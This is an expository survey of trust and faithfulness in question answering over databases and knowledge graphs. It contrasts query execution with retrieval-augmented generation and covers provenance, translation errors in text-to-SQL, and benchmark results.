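# Trust and faithfulness in question answering over structured data: running a query versus reading retrieved evidence

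## Two ways to answer a question from a database

Question answering over structured data means answering questions asked in ordinary language from data kept in a fixed form, such as a database of hospital visits or a public collection of facts like Wikidata. For decades, getting an answer normally meant writing a query in a formal language, which few people can do. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites industry figures that about two in three workers worldwide have access to business-intelligence tools, but only 21% feel confident working with data. Systems that accept plain questions try to close that gap in two ways. Some translate the question into a formal query, run it and return the result. Others fetch pieces of the stored data and have a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, write the answer from them. Even when both give the same answer,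 they may deserve different amounts of trust, because they can go wrong in different ways and leave different evidence to check.

### Tables, graphs and their query languages

A relational database keeps its data in tables. Each row stands for one thing and each column for one property of it. A description called the schema records which tables and columns exist and what they mean. Take a health authority with six sites and a single table, `sites`:

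| site | region | kind | visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | North | clinic | 140 |
| Birch | North | clinic | 100 |
| Cedar | North | clinic | (empty) |
| Dale | North | clinic | 60 |
| Elm | South | hospital | 200 |
| Fern | South | hospital | 90 |

Someone at the authority asks, "What is the average number of visits per site in the North?" Four sites are in the North, and three of them have figures. The figures, 140, 100 and 60, add up to 300, so the correct answer is 100. The fourth site, Cedar, has an empty cell, which means that nobody recorded a number. A recorded zero would count as a fourth figure and lower the average to 75.

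SQL, the standard language for querying tables, expresses the question like this:

```sql
SELECT AVG(visits)
FROM sites
WHERE region = 'North';
```

`FROM` names the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows whose region is North, and `AVG` takes the mean of the visits column in those rows. The database returns 100. The query has no instruction for Cedar's empty cell, so a rule of the language determines how it is treated. *Aggregate Functions*, a chapter in the manual for the widely used database PostgreSQL, defines `avg` as the mean of all non-null input values, where null marks an empty cell. *avg(), count(), max(), min(), sum()*, from the manual for another database, Yugabyte, says that such a row is "silently ignored".

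A knowledge graph stores the same information as separate facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object: (Alder, region, North), (Alder, visits, 140). Cedar would simply lack a fact for visits. The usual query language for public graphs is SPARQL, which Dublin Core, a body that sets standards for describing data, calls the SQL equivalent for this kind of store. A SPARQL query is a pattern of facts with gaps in it, and the engine looks for every way to fill the gaps:

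```sparql
SELECT (AVG(?v) AS ?average)
WHERE { ?site :region :North .
        ?site :visits ?v . }
```

Cedar has no visits fact, so it doesn't match the pattern, and the result is again 100. (The current standard is version 1.1, from 2013; W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2026) is a working draft of the next one.) In practice, the two kinds of store differ mainly in the size of their schemas. Gu, Pahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Base Question Answering*, count more than 8,000 relations and types in Freebase, a large public graph, compared with a few dozen table and column names in a typical relational database. Anyone writing a Freebase query has to find the few relations and types it needs among those thousands.

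### Translate, run, phrase; retrieve, read, write

Query-based answering begins with translation. For tables this step goes by the name text-to-SQL, and today a language model usually does it: the model receives the question and the schema and writes a query. In the example it has to match "average" to `AVG`, "visits" to the column of that name and "in the North" to a condition on `region`. It also has to get "per site" right, which needs no extra grouping because the table has one row per site. Dave and colleagues write the task as

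$$\hat{Q} = \arg\max_{Q} \Pr(Q \mid q, S)$$

where $q$ is the question, $S$ the schema and $\hat{Q}$ the query that the system settles on, namely the likeliest one given the other two. The formula has no term for being right. Dave and colleagues add that as a separate requirement: the result of running $\hat{Q}$ must coincide with the answer the question implies. A benchmark can test this, because it comes with reference answers. A system in daily use has nothing to compare with.

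The database engine then runs the query over the whole table and returns a bare value, 100. The last step is to phrase the answer. A system may just display the number, but many have a language model put it in a sentence.

Evidence-retrieval answering, better known as retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, relies more on the language model. In its standard form for databases, as described in *DBRAG* (Ampofo, Kubo and Difallah, 2026), the system selects a small subset of the tables and gives them to a language model with the question and a suitable prompt, and the model generates the final answer. The system usually selects by similarity. An encoder turns the question and each table or row into a long list of numbers, and the system keeps the tables or rows whose lists are closest to the question's. Alder's row would go into the encoder as a string of column names and values.

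For the question about the North, a good retriever returns four rows, and the model should then write that the average is 100. To get there, it must leave out Cedar, add three numbers and divide by three while generating text, with no separate program to do the arithmetic. A current model should manage this with four rows.

### An old split

Both pipelines are older than today's language models. Research on answering questions over knowledge graphs, also called knowledge bases, split early into semantic parsing and information retrieval. In *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering*, Lan, He and colleagues (2021) label the two "parse-then-execute" and "retrieve-and-generate". Their running example is a question about the first wife of the TV producer nominated for The Jeff Probst Show. A semantic parser builds and runs a query that starts at the show, follows the nominee relation, checks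 that the person is a TV producer, follows the spouse relation and takes the earliest marriage. A retrieval system extracts the part of the graph around the show, turns the question into vectors, passes scores from each entity to its neighbours and either ranks the entities or generates text. Lan and colleagues consider parsing easier to interpret, because the query shows the reasoning, and retrieval easier to train.

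In *Freebase QA*, Yao, Berant and Van Durme (2014) compared their own systems, one of each type. SEMPRE was a semantic parser. The other system, jacana-freebase, fetched the nodes around the question's topic in Freebase, often thousands of them, and used a simple classifier to decide whether each one was an answer. The test set, WebQuestions, had 2,032 questions drawn from Google's search suggestions. Normally, jacana-freebase answered only 80% of them. With its threshold lowered so that it answered all of them, it scored 35.4% and SEMPRE scored 35.7%, with partial credit for partly right answers. The difference was not statistically significant, and both systems got most questions wrong.

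The two systems tied on average, but they differed in how often they were exactly right. SEMPRE's answers matched the reference exactly on 536 questions, and jacana-freebase's on 289. When partly right answers also count, under a looser threshold, jacana-freebase is slightly ahead, 795 to 750. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that a query returns one definite set, whereas the classifier could mark several nodes at once, some of them wrong. SEMPRE could also count, pick a maximum and combine conditions, but the questions used at the time rarely required this. Yao and colleagues concluded that researchers in semantic parsing needed harder questions. The tie is therefore little evidence of how the two approaches would compare on a question like the one about the North, which needs a filter and a calculation.

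*A Survey on Complex Question Answering over Knowledge Base* (2020) reports that semantic parsing slightly outperformed most retrieval methods on harder questions, because those methods could not handle complex questions with constraints. Two years later, Gu and colleagues described the best systems as predominantly semantic parsers.

Large language models then changed both branches. In text-to-SQL, they now write the queries. The best published result in Dave and colleagues' survey on BIRD, a benchmark over 95 real databases, is an execution accuracy of 81.67%, the share of test questions where the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. In retrieval, models that write free text have largely replaced classifiers like the one in jacana-freebase. Such a classifier could pick the wrong node, but only from those that existed. A text generator can also hallucinate, producing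 a value that is neither in the store nor follows from its contents.

### Where the line runs

Both kinds of system can now use language models and database queries, so a system's label no longer identifies its method. The two methods differ in which component produces the final value. An answer is query-based if a query engine computes or selects the value and any language model afterwards only repeats it. If the language model instead produces the value from material in its input, the answer comes from evidence retrieval, regardless of how the material got there.

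Two recent systems are labeled in ways that suggest the wrong category. DBRAG answers by running a query, although Ampofo and colleagues present it as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It narrows a large collection to 50 candidate tables and then to five, with two sample rows from each table to help with the choice. The model then writes operations that a program executes over the full tables, not just the sample rows, which counts as a query here. The system in *Interpretable Question Answering with Knowledge Graphs* (Aneja, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) answers from retrieved evidence, although the paper presents it as doing without RAG. It queries a graph database only to find entities that resemble the question, and a small paraphrasing model writes the answer from the facts that come back.

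The same thing can happen within one short exchange. Suppose a model writes `SELECT * FROM sites WHERE region = 'North'`, gets four rows back and averages the visits in its reply. Although the model used SQL, it calculated the average itself. The database engine would have done the calculation if the query had used `AVG(visits)` in place of the star. This difference matters much less for a plain lookup, such as Alder's visits, because the model only has to copy 140 from a row. Hybrid systems use both methods within one answer, so a single sentence can combine results from the engine with the model's own.

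### Correct, faithful, verifiable

An answer is correct if it is true and answers the question. "Elm had 200 visits" is true, but it doesn't answer a question about the North. An answer is faithful if it follows from the data or evidence that the system gives as its basis, whether or not that basis is right. It is verifiable to the extent that someone outside the system can check it with reasonable effort. Provenance, a record of which stored items went into an answer and how they combined, makes checking easier.

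An answer can easily have one of these properties without the other. Suppose Birch really had 130 visits and a clerk typed 100. A system that runs the query and reports an average of 100 for the North is faithful to the table but wrong, because the true average is 110.

An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for hallucinations in summaries, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell and an answer that states that water is odorless. The same mismatch occurs with citations whenever an answer is right but the cited source does not support it. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) describes this as an acute problem for long answers.

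An answer can also be true even if the reader can't check it. For example, someone without access to the database might see only the number 100, with no query or rows to support it.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, use a stricter and narrower notion of verifiability, taken from Wikipedia's editing rules. Citations must fully support every statement, and each citation must support the statement it is attached to. They audited four generative search engines in early 2023 and found that 51.5% of sentences were fully supported. Those products are long out of date, but the two measures remain useful. The definition doesn't account for the effort of checking. An average can meet it whether it cites four rows or four million, although no reader will add up four million rows by hand.

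Correctness and faithfulness get mixed up even in research that sets out to measure them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write them as two tests that an answer $a$ can fail. Let $R$ be the reference material and $c$ a claim in the answer; $R \models c$ means that the reference supports the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts it. The answer fails on faithfulness if

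$$\exists c \in \text{claims}(a) : R \not\models c$$

which means that a single unsupported claim is enough. It fails on factual correctness if, for at least one claim, either $R \models \neg c$ or the claim is both specific (a date, a name, a number) and false. The tests agree about a right answer that stands alone, about a right answer with a false detail added, and about a wrong answer. They disagree about a right answer with a true detail that the reference happens to lack. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 question–answer pairs for correctness and compared automatic labellers with them. Labellers that worked on the faithfulness criterion erred mostly by flagging answers that the human annotator had passed.

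The correctness test counts any contradiction of $R$ as an error, which assumes that $R$ is right. The odorless-water answer therefore fails on correctness too, and so would a reply of 110 for the North if it were checked against a table in which the clerk had mistyped Birch's figure. The assumption is mostly harmless for the short reference answers of a quiz benchmark, but it is a problem for a live database that people fill in by hand, because the entries themselves may be wrong.

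Unfaithful answers are still unacceptable, even though some are true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call content that is correct but absent from the source "factual hallucination", such as the right year for an election. Over 90% of the additions that came from outside the document were wrong. Today's models encode far more knowledge than the ones tested then, so the share has surely shifted, but a reader who sees only the answer still cannot tell whether an addition is correct.

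The word "faithful" has other uses in this literature, which causes confusion. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use it only for a citation whose document caused the model's statement. If a model produces "Berlin" as the capital of Germany from its training and then attaches a document that agrees, the citation is correct but, in their sense, unfaithful. They found up to 57% of citations to be of this kind. Gu and colleagues call a query faithful when it returns a non-empty result. Both uses differ from asking whether an answer follows from its stated basis, which an outsider can determine by comparing the two, without seeing inside the model.

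### Trustworthiness and trust

Users may trust a system that is not trustworthy, or fail to trust one that is. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls a system trustworthy with respect to a "contract" if it is capable of keeping to it. For the health authority, the contract might be that any number on the screen is what the table gives for the question. A user trusts the system when they perceive it as trustworthy and accept the risk of relying on it. In this account, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by measuring people's trust before and after making the system better or worse. If trust does not change, it came from something else, perhaps the look of the interface.

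Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, did roughly the reverse. They took all their answers from one chatbot and varied only the citations. In the study, 303 people each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the replies from 1 to 10. Each reply had zero, one or five links. Some participants got valid links, to web pages found by a search for that reply, and others got random links, taken from other people's questions. People trusted replies with links more than replies without. Ding and colleagues report that this held even for random links, though these raised trust less than valid ones. Five links raised trust no more than one did. People checked links on 193 of 1,976 replies, just under 10%, counting hovering over a link with the mouse as a check. When they checked random links, the advantage in trust over replies without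 links disappeared.

So some of the trust came from the appearance of evidence alone. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trust requires something at stake, and by that standard the experiment measured a fairly weak form of it. Participants were paid two dollars, asked whatever they liked, and lost nothing if a reply was wrong. Someone deciding whether to close a clinic based on that average might check more often.

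## What running a query guarantees

Someone who does want to check the average for the North can take the system's SQL and run it again. Call the query $q$, the database $D$ and the result $q(D)$. Apart from a few exceptions described below, the rules of the query language fix $q(D)$, so anyone with both $q$ and $D$ will get the same result. The answer is then correct if three premises hold:

1. The query $q$ expresses the question that the person asked.
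2. The database $D$ is right, and complete, for that question.
3. The final wording reports $q(D)$ accurately.

Running the query guarantees that $q(D)$ is computed correctly from $q$ and $D$, but it guarantees none of the three. This is still valuable, because a language model that adds up a long column as it writes can make a mistake at any row, and may make one at a different row next time.

Each premise can fail even when the engine runs the query correctly. If the model leaves out the `WHERE` line, the query averages all five recorded figures and returns 118. If Cedar really had 20 visits that nobody entered, the true average is 80, but the query still returns 100. If the reply says "the four sites in the North averaged 100 visits", it misstates the result, because the average covers only three of them. Running the query again would not reveal any of these errors. A right answer doesn't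 show that the premises held, either. A query that filtered for clinics instead of the North would also return 100, because the clinics in this table happen to be the same four sites.

### Which rows an answer came from

Rerunning a query confirms the number but doesn't show which data produced it. Database researchers have developed ways to record this information, called provenance. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes where-provenance, the place a value came from, from why-provenance, the source data that influenced its presence in the result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) adds a record of how the rows combined, and *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares all three.

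Where-provenance is the simplest kind of provenance. If the question is how many visits Alder had, the 140 in the answer is copied from one cell, and that cell is its where-provenance. Only copied values have where-provenance. The average of 100 is calculated, so it has none, even though Birch's row happens to contain a 100. A tool that highlighted matching cells would wrongly show Birch's row as the source of the average.

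Why-provenance describes each item in a query's result by its witnesses, which are sets of rows that are enough to put the item there. For the question "Which regions have a clinic?", the answer, the North, has four witnesses, because the row for Alder, Birch, Cedar or Dale is enough on its own. If Cedar turned out to be a hospital, the answer would still be the North.

For how-provenance, Green and colleagues give each stored row a variable and build a polynomial for every row of the result. Addition marks alternatives, and multiplication marks rows used together. Write $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for the rows of Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dale, and suppose that a second table names a manager for each region, with $n$ for the North's row. The question "Which managers have a clinic in their region?" then returns the North's manager with the provenance

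$$n \cdot a + n \cdot b + n \cdot c + n \cdot d$$

Setting a row's variable to zero shows what depends on that row. If $c$ is zero, three terms remain and the query still returns the answer, but if $n$ is zero, no terms remain and the answer is lost.

A plain list of contributing rows would hide that difference. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results both draw on stored rows $r$ and $s$, but their polynomials are $2s^2 + rs$ and $2r^2 + rs$. If $r$ proves unreliable, setting it to zero leaves $2s^2$ for the first result and nothing for the second. Green and colleagues call the plain list why-provenance, while Cheney and colleagues call it lineage and keep "why" for the separate witnesses. Substituting the number of copies of each row gives the number of copies of the result. With five copies of $r$ and one of $s$ in the table, $2r^2 + rs$ equals 55.

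All of this applies to the query that ran, and a different query for the same question can have different provenance. Cheney and colleagues give the example of a travel site with a table of agencies and a table of tours, both containing the agency's name. A query for agencies that offer boat trips can take the name from either table. The two versions return the same result on every database, but the where-provenance of the name differs. When a language model writes the SQL, its arbitrary choice between two equally good queries can therefore change the evidence a reader sees. This matters for systems that show provenance to users, such as the one in *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations* (2024), which uses why-provenance to explain generated queries.

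### Totals and missing rows

Witnesses work for the clinic question because one clinic in the North is enough, whatever else the table contains. But extra rows can change an average. Birch's row alone gives 100, and so do Alder and Dale together, but Birch and Alder give 120. The 100 in the answer comes from Alder, Birch and Dale jointly, so a useful record should also show what the average would be without any one of them.

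Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, proved that annotations on whole rows cannot deliver this for totals in the way that polynomials do for simpler queries. One could list the result for every set of rows that might survive, but three rows already have seven non-empty subsets, and twenty rows have more than a million. Their solution is to annotate the value itself. The total for the North becomes

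$$a \otimes 140 + b \otimes 100 + d \otimes 60$$

where $a \otimes 140$ means "140, if Alder's row is there". The expression stays at a manageable size as the data grow. The method covers operations such as sum, minimum and maximum, where neither order nor grouping matters. An average isn't one of these, but a total and a count together yield it, and the count is $a \otimes 1 + b \otimes 1 + d \otimes 1$. Setting $a$ to zero leaves a total of 160 over two sites, which makes 80.

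Cedar, whose cell is empty, appears nowhere in these expressions, so even a perfect record of how the query produced 100 doesn't show that the North has a fourth site. Provenance covers what went into a result, but whether anything else should have gone in depends on whether the data is complete.

Comparisons between totals add another difficulty. The North had more visits than the South, 300 to 290, but deleting certain rows would change that. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep the whole comparison as a new symbol until someone decides which rows to count. Provenance for queries that use `HAVING`, SQL's keyword for filtering on totals, was still a research topic when *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) appeared.

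Other answers rest on an absence. The answer to "Does the South have a clinic?" is no because none of the six rows fits, and one new row could overturn it. The polynomials of Green and colleagues have no subtraction and cover only positive queries, which never test for something missing. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) calls this a main limitation of the approach. Amsterdamer and colleagues constructed a form of subtraction from their treatment of totals, but considered it "probably not the last word". Whether a question requires a test for absence can depend on how the data are stored. "Which sites have no figure for visits?" is an ordinary lookup in the table, where Cedar's row contains an empty cell. In the graph, Cedar has no fact for visits, so the query has to test for absence.

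### When a rerun gives a different result

Reproducing a query's result requires the data it ran on as well as the saved query. If Cedar reports 20 visits on Tuesday, the query that returned 100 on Monday now returns 80, and nobody can reproduce the 100 without a copy of Monday's table. A query for "last month" that reads the date from the computer's clock can return a different result even if the data stay the same. Agencies also revise official statistics, which can change the result of a query over them. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) mentions a comparison between published US economic figures that reverses from one release to another.

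Ties are a gap in the rules of the language. Suppose Birch had also recorded 140 visits, and someone asks which site in the North had the most. A typical query sorts the sites and keeps one row:

```sql
SELECT site FROM sites
WHERE region = 'North'
ORDER BY visits DESC
LIMIT 1;
```

SQL doesn't determine whether Alder or Birch comes first, so the engine may return one today and the other tomorrow from identical data. A second sort column, such as the site's name, removes the ambiguity. Empty cells can also make results differ between database products. By default, PostgreSQL puts them first in a descending sort and MySQL puts them last. On the original table, which has no tie, PostgreSQL would return Cedar, the one site with no figure, and MySQL would return Alder. For someone else to be able to repeat the calculation, the record therefore has to include the engine as well as the query and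 the data.

A language model can also word the same query result in different ways. Given a result of 100, it might write, "Sites in the North averaged 100 visits, reflecting steady demand." The number is faithful, but nothing in the table supports "steady demand". Nasir and colleagues warn that even connecting phrases can introduce unsupported claims about cause, comparison or time, and they say a design that adds such prose would need to check each claim separately. A rule against the model supplying values would not catch "steady demand", because the phrase contains no value. A fixed template is safer, provided it puts the right number under the right label.

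### "Faithful by construction"

Research on how language models reason makes a bolder case for execution. A model often does better on a hard problem if it writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before answering, but those steps may not be what produced the answer. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, give the example of a school problem about John, who has 13 Lego sets. He sells some for 15 dollars each, buys eight video games for 20 dollars each and has 5 dollars left. The problem asks how many sets he still has. The model wrote that he had earned 195 dollars and spent 160, that he must have had 200 in total, and that he had 0 sets left. Nothing in the steps leads to 0. (John needed 165 dollars, so he sold 11 sets and kept two.) *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also cites cases in which the written steps contained errors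 but the final answer was right, a sign that the model may have used steps it did not write down.

In Lyu and colleagues' remedy, the model translates the problem into a program with comments, and a deterministic solver, such as a Python interpreter, runs it. Because the program's output is the answer, they call the method "faithful-by-construction". They tested it on ten datasets with Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and it beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine. The average gain was 18.1 percentage points on logical inference and between 1.9 and 4.4 points on planning, multi-step questions and arithmetic problems. Codex is obsolete, so these gains are weak evidence about current models, but the argument that the method is faithful by design doesn't depend on them.

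Here, an explanation is "faithful" if it accurately represents how the system reached its answer. The word can also mean that an answer follows from its stated basis. The two senses are close in text-to-SQL, because the query explains the result and, together with the data, is also its basis.

The objection is that the construction covers only the solver's half. A model still translates the question, and nothing guarantees that it does so correctly. Lyu and colleagues' main experiments did not enforce agreement between the comments and the code, so the comment "sites in the North" could appear above a line that selects hospitals. In some tasks the model also supplied the facts. Asked whether a pear would sink in water, it wrote from memory that a pear has a density of about 0.6 grams per cubic centimetre and water a density of 1. The solver compared the two numbers and returned "No". Had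 the model written 1.6 for the pear, the solver would have returned "Yes" just as faithfully. SQL can hide the same problem, for example when a query converts currencies at an exchange rate the model remembered. A later version of Lyu and colleagues' abstract drops "faithful-by-construction" and calls the method "a reasoning framework involving two stages", though the stages are unchanged.

Similar systems state this condition explicitly. *Logic-LM* (2023), which passes logic problems to a symbolic solver, guarantees faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If faithfulness means following from the stated basis, this condition is stricter than necessary, because the result follows from the formulation even when the formulation is wrong and the user gets an incorrect answer. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) likewise describes solving as deterministic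 once the program is correct, with model errors possible before that point.

*Logic-LM* also has the model revise its formulation after the solver reports an error. This helps with a misplaced bracket, but a well-formed program for the wrong problem produces no error message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists brittleness to syntax errors among the drawbacks of external solvers. For a user's trust, a syntax error is one of the better failures because it is visible. The survey also describes FLARE, a method that writes a logic program and then has a language model simulate running it, so even correct execution is not guaranteed.

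### OntoKG-EQ and its conditions

OntoKG-EQ, built by Nasir and colleagues, is a knowledge graph for stock analysts that uses no language model to get from question to answer. Its designers fixed five kinds of question in advance, such as which companies outperformed both their sector and the market, and wrote a SPARQL query for each. Rules turn matches into recorded findings. A program then attaches evidence to each finding, meaning the figures that are supposed to justify it, and fixed code displays them. The paper describes the process as "conditional on correct queries, evidence selection and rendering", and adds that the design doesn't establish whether the sources are true. Nasir and colleagues tested several of these conditions. Three of the conditions match the premises above. The fourth, evidence selection, requires the displayed figures to be the ones that decided the result.

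Evidence selection failed for two of the 21 findings in the original release. The rule behind them flags a company if an announcement coincided with an unusual return or unusual trading volume. Volume had triggered the rule in both cases, but the evidence bundle contained only the return. Both findings held on the stored data, but a reader who examined the evidence would have found nothing to support them. The graphs had passed all their structural checks. Nasir and colleagues caught the fault by testing each finding's condition separately against the whole graph, the figures declared as its support, and the figures actually delivered. Each test comes out positive, false or unknown. After the repair, all 21 findings had sufficient evidence.

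An existing provenance tool for SPARQL did part of this work. It traced each of 1,044 stored observations to exactly four facts, and each of 12 candidate answers to a harder query to exactly 15. When Nasir and colleagues included the numerical comparison in the query, the tool's rewritten version returned no rows, so they had to apply the comparison afterwards.

Some labels were also wrong. The original graph contained a figure named "cumulative abnormal return", which should measure how far a share moved beyond the market. The program only added up the daily returns it was given, which for Indonesia were ordinary returns, and did not subtract the market's return. Every rerun would have reproduced the same sum under the wrong name. A corrected release subtracts the market's return.

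In a small survey, 17 people rated their trust in eight of the system's statements on a seven-point scale, first without the evidence and then with it. Average trust rose from 2.93 to 5.79. Because everyone saw the two versions in the same order and nobody had to find an error, Nasir and colleagues treat the result as a preference for the display with evidence.

Their most convincing test uses public data on hospital waiting times. For August 2026 they asked which providers in England had at least 92% of their open waits for treatment within 18 weeks. With $N$ waits inside the limit out of a total of $T$, the condition is

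$$T > 0 \ \text{ and } \ 100N \geq 92T$$

which avoids rounding a percentage near the threshold. Of 532 providers, 91 met the standard and 441 did not, and the underlying counts matched the publisher's own workbook for every one. The workbook listed one more provider, with a total of zero and no records in the raw file. OntoKG-EQ reports that provider as unavailable, where SQL's average left Cedar out without a word. The raw file and the workbook come from the same reporting exercise, so the match confirms the extraction and the arithmetic but not what the hospitals reported. Nasir and colleagues also reran the test with other thresholds. At 90%, 118 providers pass, and at 95% only 67 do, so a query with the wrong threshold would run without complaint and give a very different picture.

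Wrong data are harder to catch. Nasir and colleagues made five deliberate changes to the financial graph. The structural checks detected none of them, and the evidence audit detected three. The audit missed a plausible change to a number that left the finding's condition true, and a properly formed link to the wrong source. They also sampled 52 financial cases, which depended on 2,357 spreadsheet cells. No case had all its inputs independently reviewed, and 2,271 of the cells had a recorded origin but no review. Some of the cells they compared with an outside source were wrong. The spreadsheet gave Pakistan's main share index as 157,496.1 on both 12 and 13 March 2026, while the regulator's report gave 154,421.43 and 153,866.17.

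## Queries that run and answer the wrong question

Even when the data is correct, a query can return a wrong answer if it doesn't express the question someone asked. The database engine can't detect this because it receives only the query. It returns an error if the query names a column that doesn't exist, but not if the model picked the wrong one of two existing columns.

### Where translation goes wrong

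Any single step in translating the question about the North into a query can go wrong, from matching names to choosing a calculation. Questions that span several tables also need joins, which link rows in one table to rows in another. The correct query returns 100, and each query below differs from it in one place.

| What goes wrong | In the query | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of a column | `AVG(visit_count)` | error message |
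| Stored value | `region = 'north'` | empty (in PostgreSQL) |
| Missing filter | no `WHERE` line | 118 |
| Wrong column in the filter | `kind = 'clinic'` | 100 |
| Join that repeats rows | `sites` joined to a list of inspections | 116 |
| Wrong calculation | `SUM(visits)` | 300 |
| Empty cells | `AVG(COALESCE(visits, 0))` | 75 |

`COALESCE(visits, 0)` turns Cedar's empty cell into a zero. The join needs a second table, here an imaginary list of safety inspections with three entries for Alder and one for every other site. Joining the two tables produces one row per inspection, and Alder's 140 enters the average three times:

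$$\frac{3 \times 140 + 100 + 60}{5} = 116$$

The misspelled column stops the query, so the user sees that something failed. The lowercase "north" is easier to miss. PostgreSQL treats "north" and "North" as different values, so it finds no matching rows and returns an empty average, which should make a reader suspicious. If the question were how many sites the North has, the same mistake would return 0, which looks like an ordinary answer. The remaining mistakes return a number with no sign that anything is wrong.

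Matching names to stored entities is harder in a knowledge graph, because many graphs identify things by number. In Wikidata, Skype is Q40984 and the relation "developer" is P178. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, asked eleven open models to write Wikidata queries without giving them the identifiers. Mistral-Large did best. Of its 471 queries, 447 were valid SPARQL and 30 returned the right answer. When the prompt listed the identifiers each question needed, the model got 279 of 460 right. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and ran in a compressed form that may have reduced their accuracy, but the gap between 447 and 30 is a reason not to judge a system by whether its queries run. Looking up the identifiers first avoids much of the problem.

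Tables and columns usually have readable names, and models rely on them heavily. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the business terms for a database but hid the names of its tables and columns. The model guessed the names well enough to answer 76.8% of the questions. After they renamed the tables and columns to codes such as `t_8e107`, it answered 22.2%. Names in old company databases are often closer to these codes, such as `ACCT_BAL_AMT_USD`.

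Even when column names are clear, a question can match more than one column. One benchmark question asks for schools in Riverside, which could be a city, a county or a school district. In that database, filtering by city returns seven rows, by county sixty, and by district six.

### Fixing the loud errors

Queries that fail to run are easier to fix than queries that run and answer the wrong question, because the system can return the error message to the model and let it try again, or show it the schema more clearly from the start. Agrawal and Indukuri (2026) tried the second approach in *Schema-First Retrieval*, using 96 questions from BIRD. The same model wrote SQL either from the full schema or from a short selection of tables, columns and definitions relevant to the question. The selection reduced the number of queries that failed to run from 15 to 6. Many of the failures had been trivial,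 such as writing `County Name` without the quotation marks required for a name containing a space.

Correct results rose only from 33 to 35, well within chance, while queries that ran but returned a wrong result rose from 48 to 55. Most of the repaired queries no longer raised an error but still returned a wrong result.

ESQ-Bench has the same pattern on a larger scale. For this benchmark, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *ESQ-Bench*, wrote 550 questions over six made-up company databases with between 10 and 177 tables each. The databases run on Oracle, a commercial product common in large firms, and the larger ones imitate the mess of a real company. In the banking database, for instance, customers appear under four names: customer, party, client and counterparty. Mishra and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with and without hints about the schema:

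| GPT-4o on 550 questions | Without hints | With hints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query ran, result matched the reference | 239 | 307 |
| Query ran, result did not match | 75 | 182 |
| No query, or query failed | 236 | 61 |

With the hints, 68 more questions got a right answer, but the share of returned results that were wrong also rose, from 24% to 37%. Mishra and colleagues attribute this rise to the hard questions. Without hints, most of these fail early because the queries use invented table and column names, so the results that are returned come mostly from easier questions. With hints, the hard questions produce an answer, but it is often wrong.

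A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 357 of the 550 right with hints. In 119 of its 193 failures, the query ran but returned a wrong result. The share of queries that crash is therefore a poor guide to the share of answers that are wrong, and a system can look more dependable just because its mistakes no longer produce error messages.

### Right by accident

Benchmarks detect silent errors by running the generated query and a reference query and comparing their results. This can miss errors, because two different queries can return the same result on one database and different results on another. On the `sites` table, the query that filters for clinics passes because it returns 100, as the right query does. If Elm, in the South, were reclassified as a clinic, the right query would still return 100, since Elm's region wouldn't change. The clinic query would average 140, 100, 60 and 200, and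 return 125.

In 2020 Zhong and colleagues turned this idea into a method. They run the generated query and the reference query on a suite of databases that share a schema but hold different data. They accept the generated query only if the results agree on every database, so adding databases can only make the test stricter. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports that the suite for one benchmark with 19 schemas adds 651 databases, between 24 and 59 per schema, to the 19 that came with the benchmark.

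*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) gives one indication of how often wrong queries return the right result by accident. While correcting a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, Jin and Zhu found six where this happened, and they changed the data so that correct and wrong queries would give different results. One of the six asks for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them alphabetically can get the order wrong, but it happened to find the right driver in the original data. Jin and Zhu added a lap of 11:00.365, which comes alphabetically before any time starting with a 2, although it is far slower.

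ESQ-Bench also set out to measure these cases, which it calls "silent divergence". It sensibly defines a query as silently divergent if its result matches both the reference and a deliberately wrong query, or if it breaks a stated requirement on a second database built to test that requirement. But its headline figure is for "operational" divergence, which mostly means that the text of the SQL differs from the reference. ESQ-Bench reports this for 92% to 99% of GPT-4o's passing queries, depending on the difficulty of the database, but two correct queries for the same question usually differ in their text. Mishra and colleagues checked four questions about empty cells against the formal definition and confirmed no cases of silent divergence.

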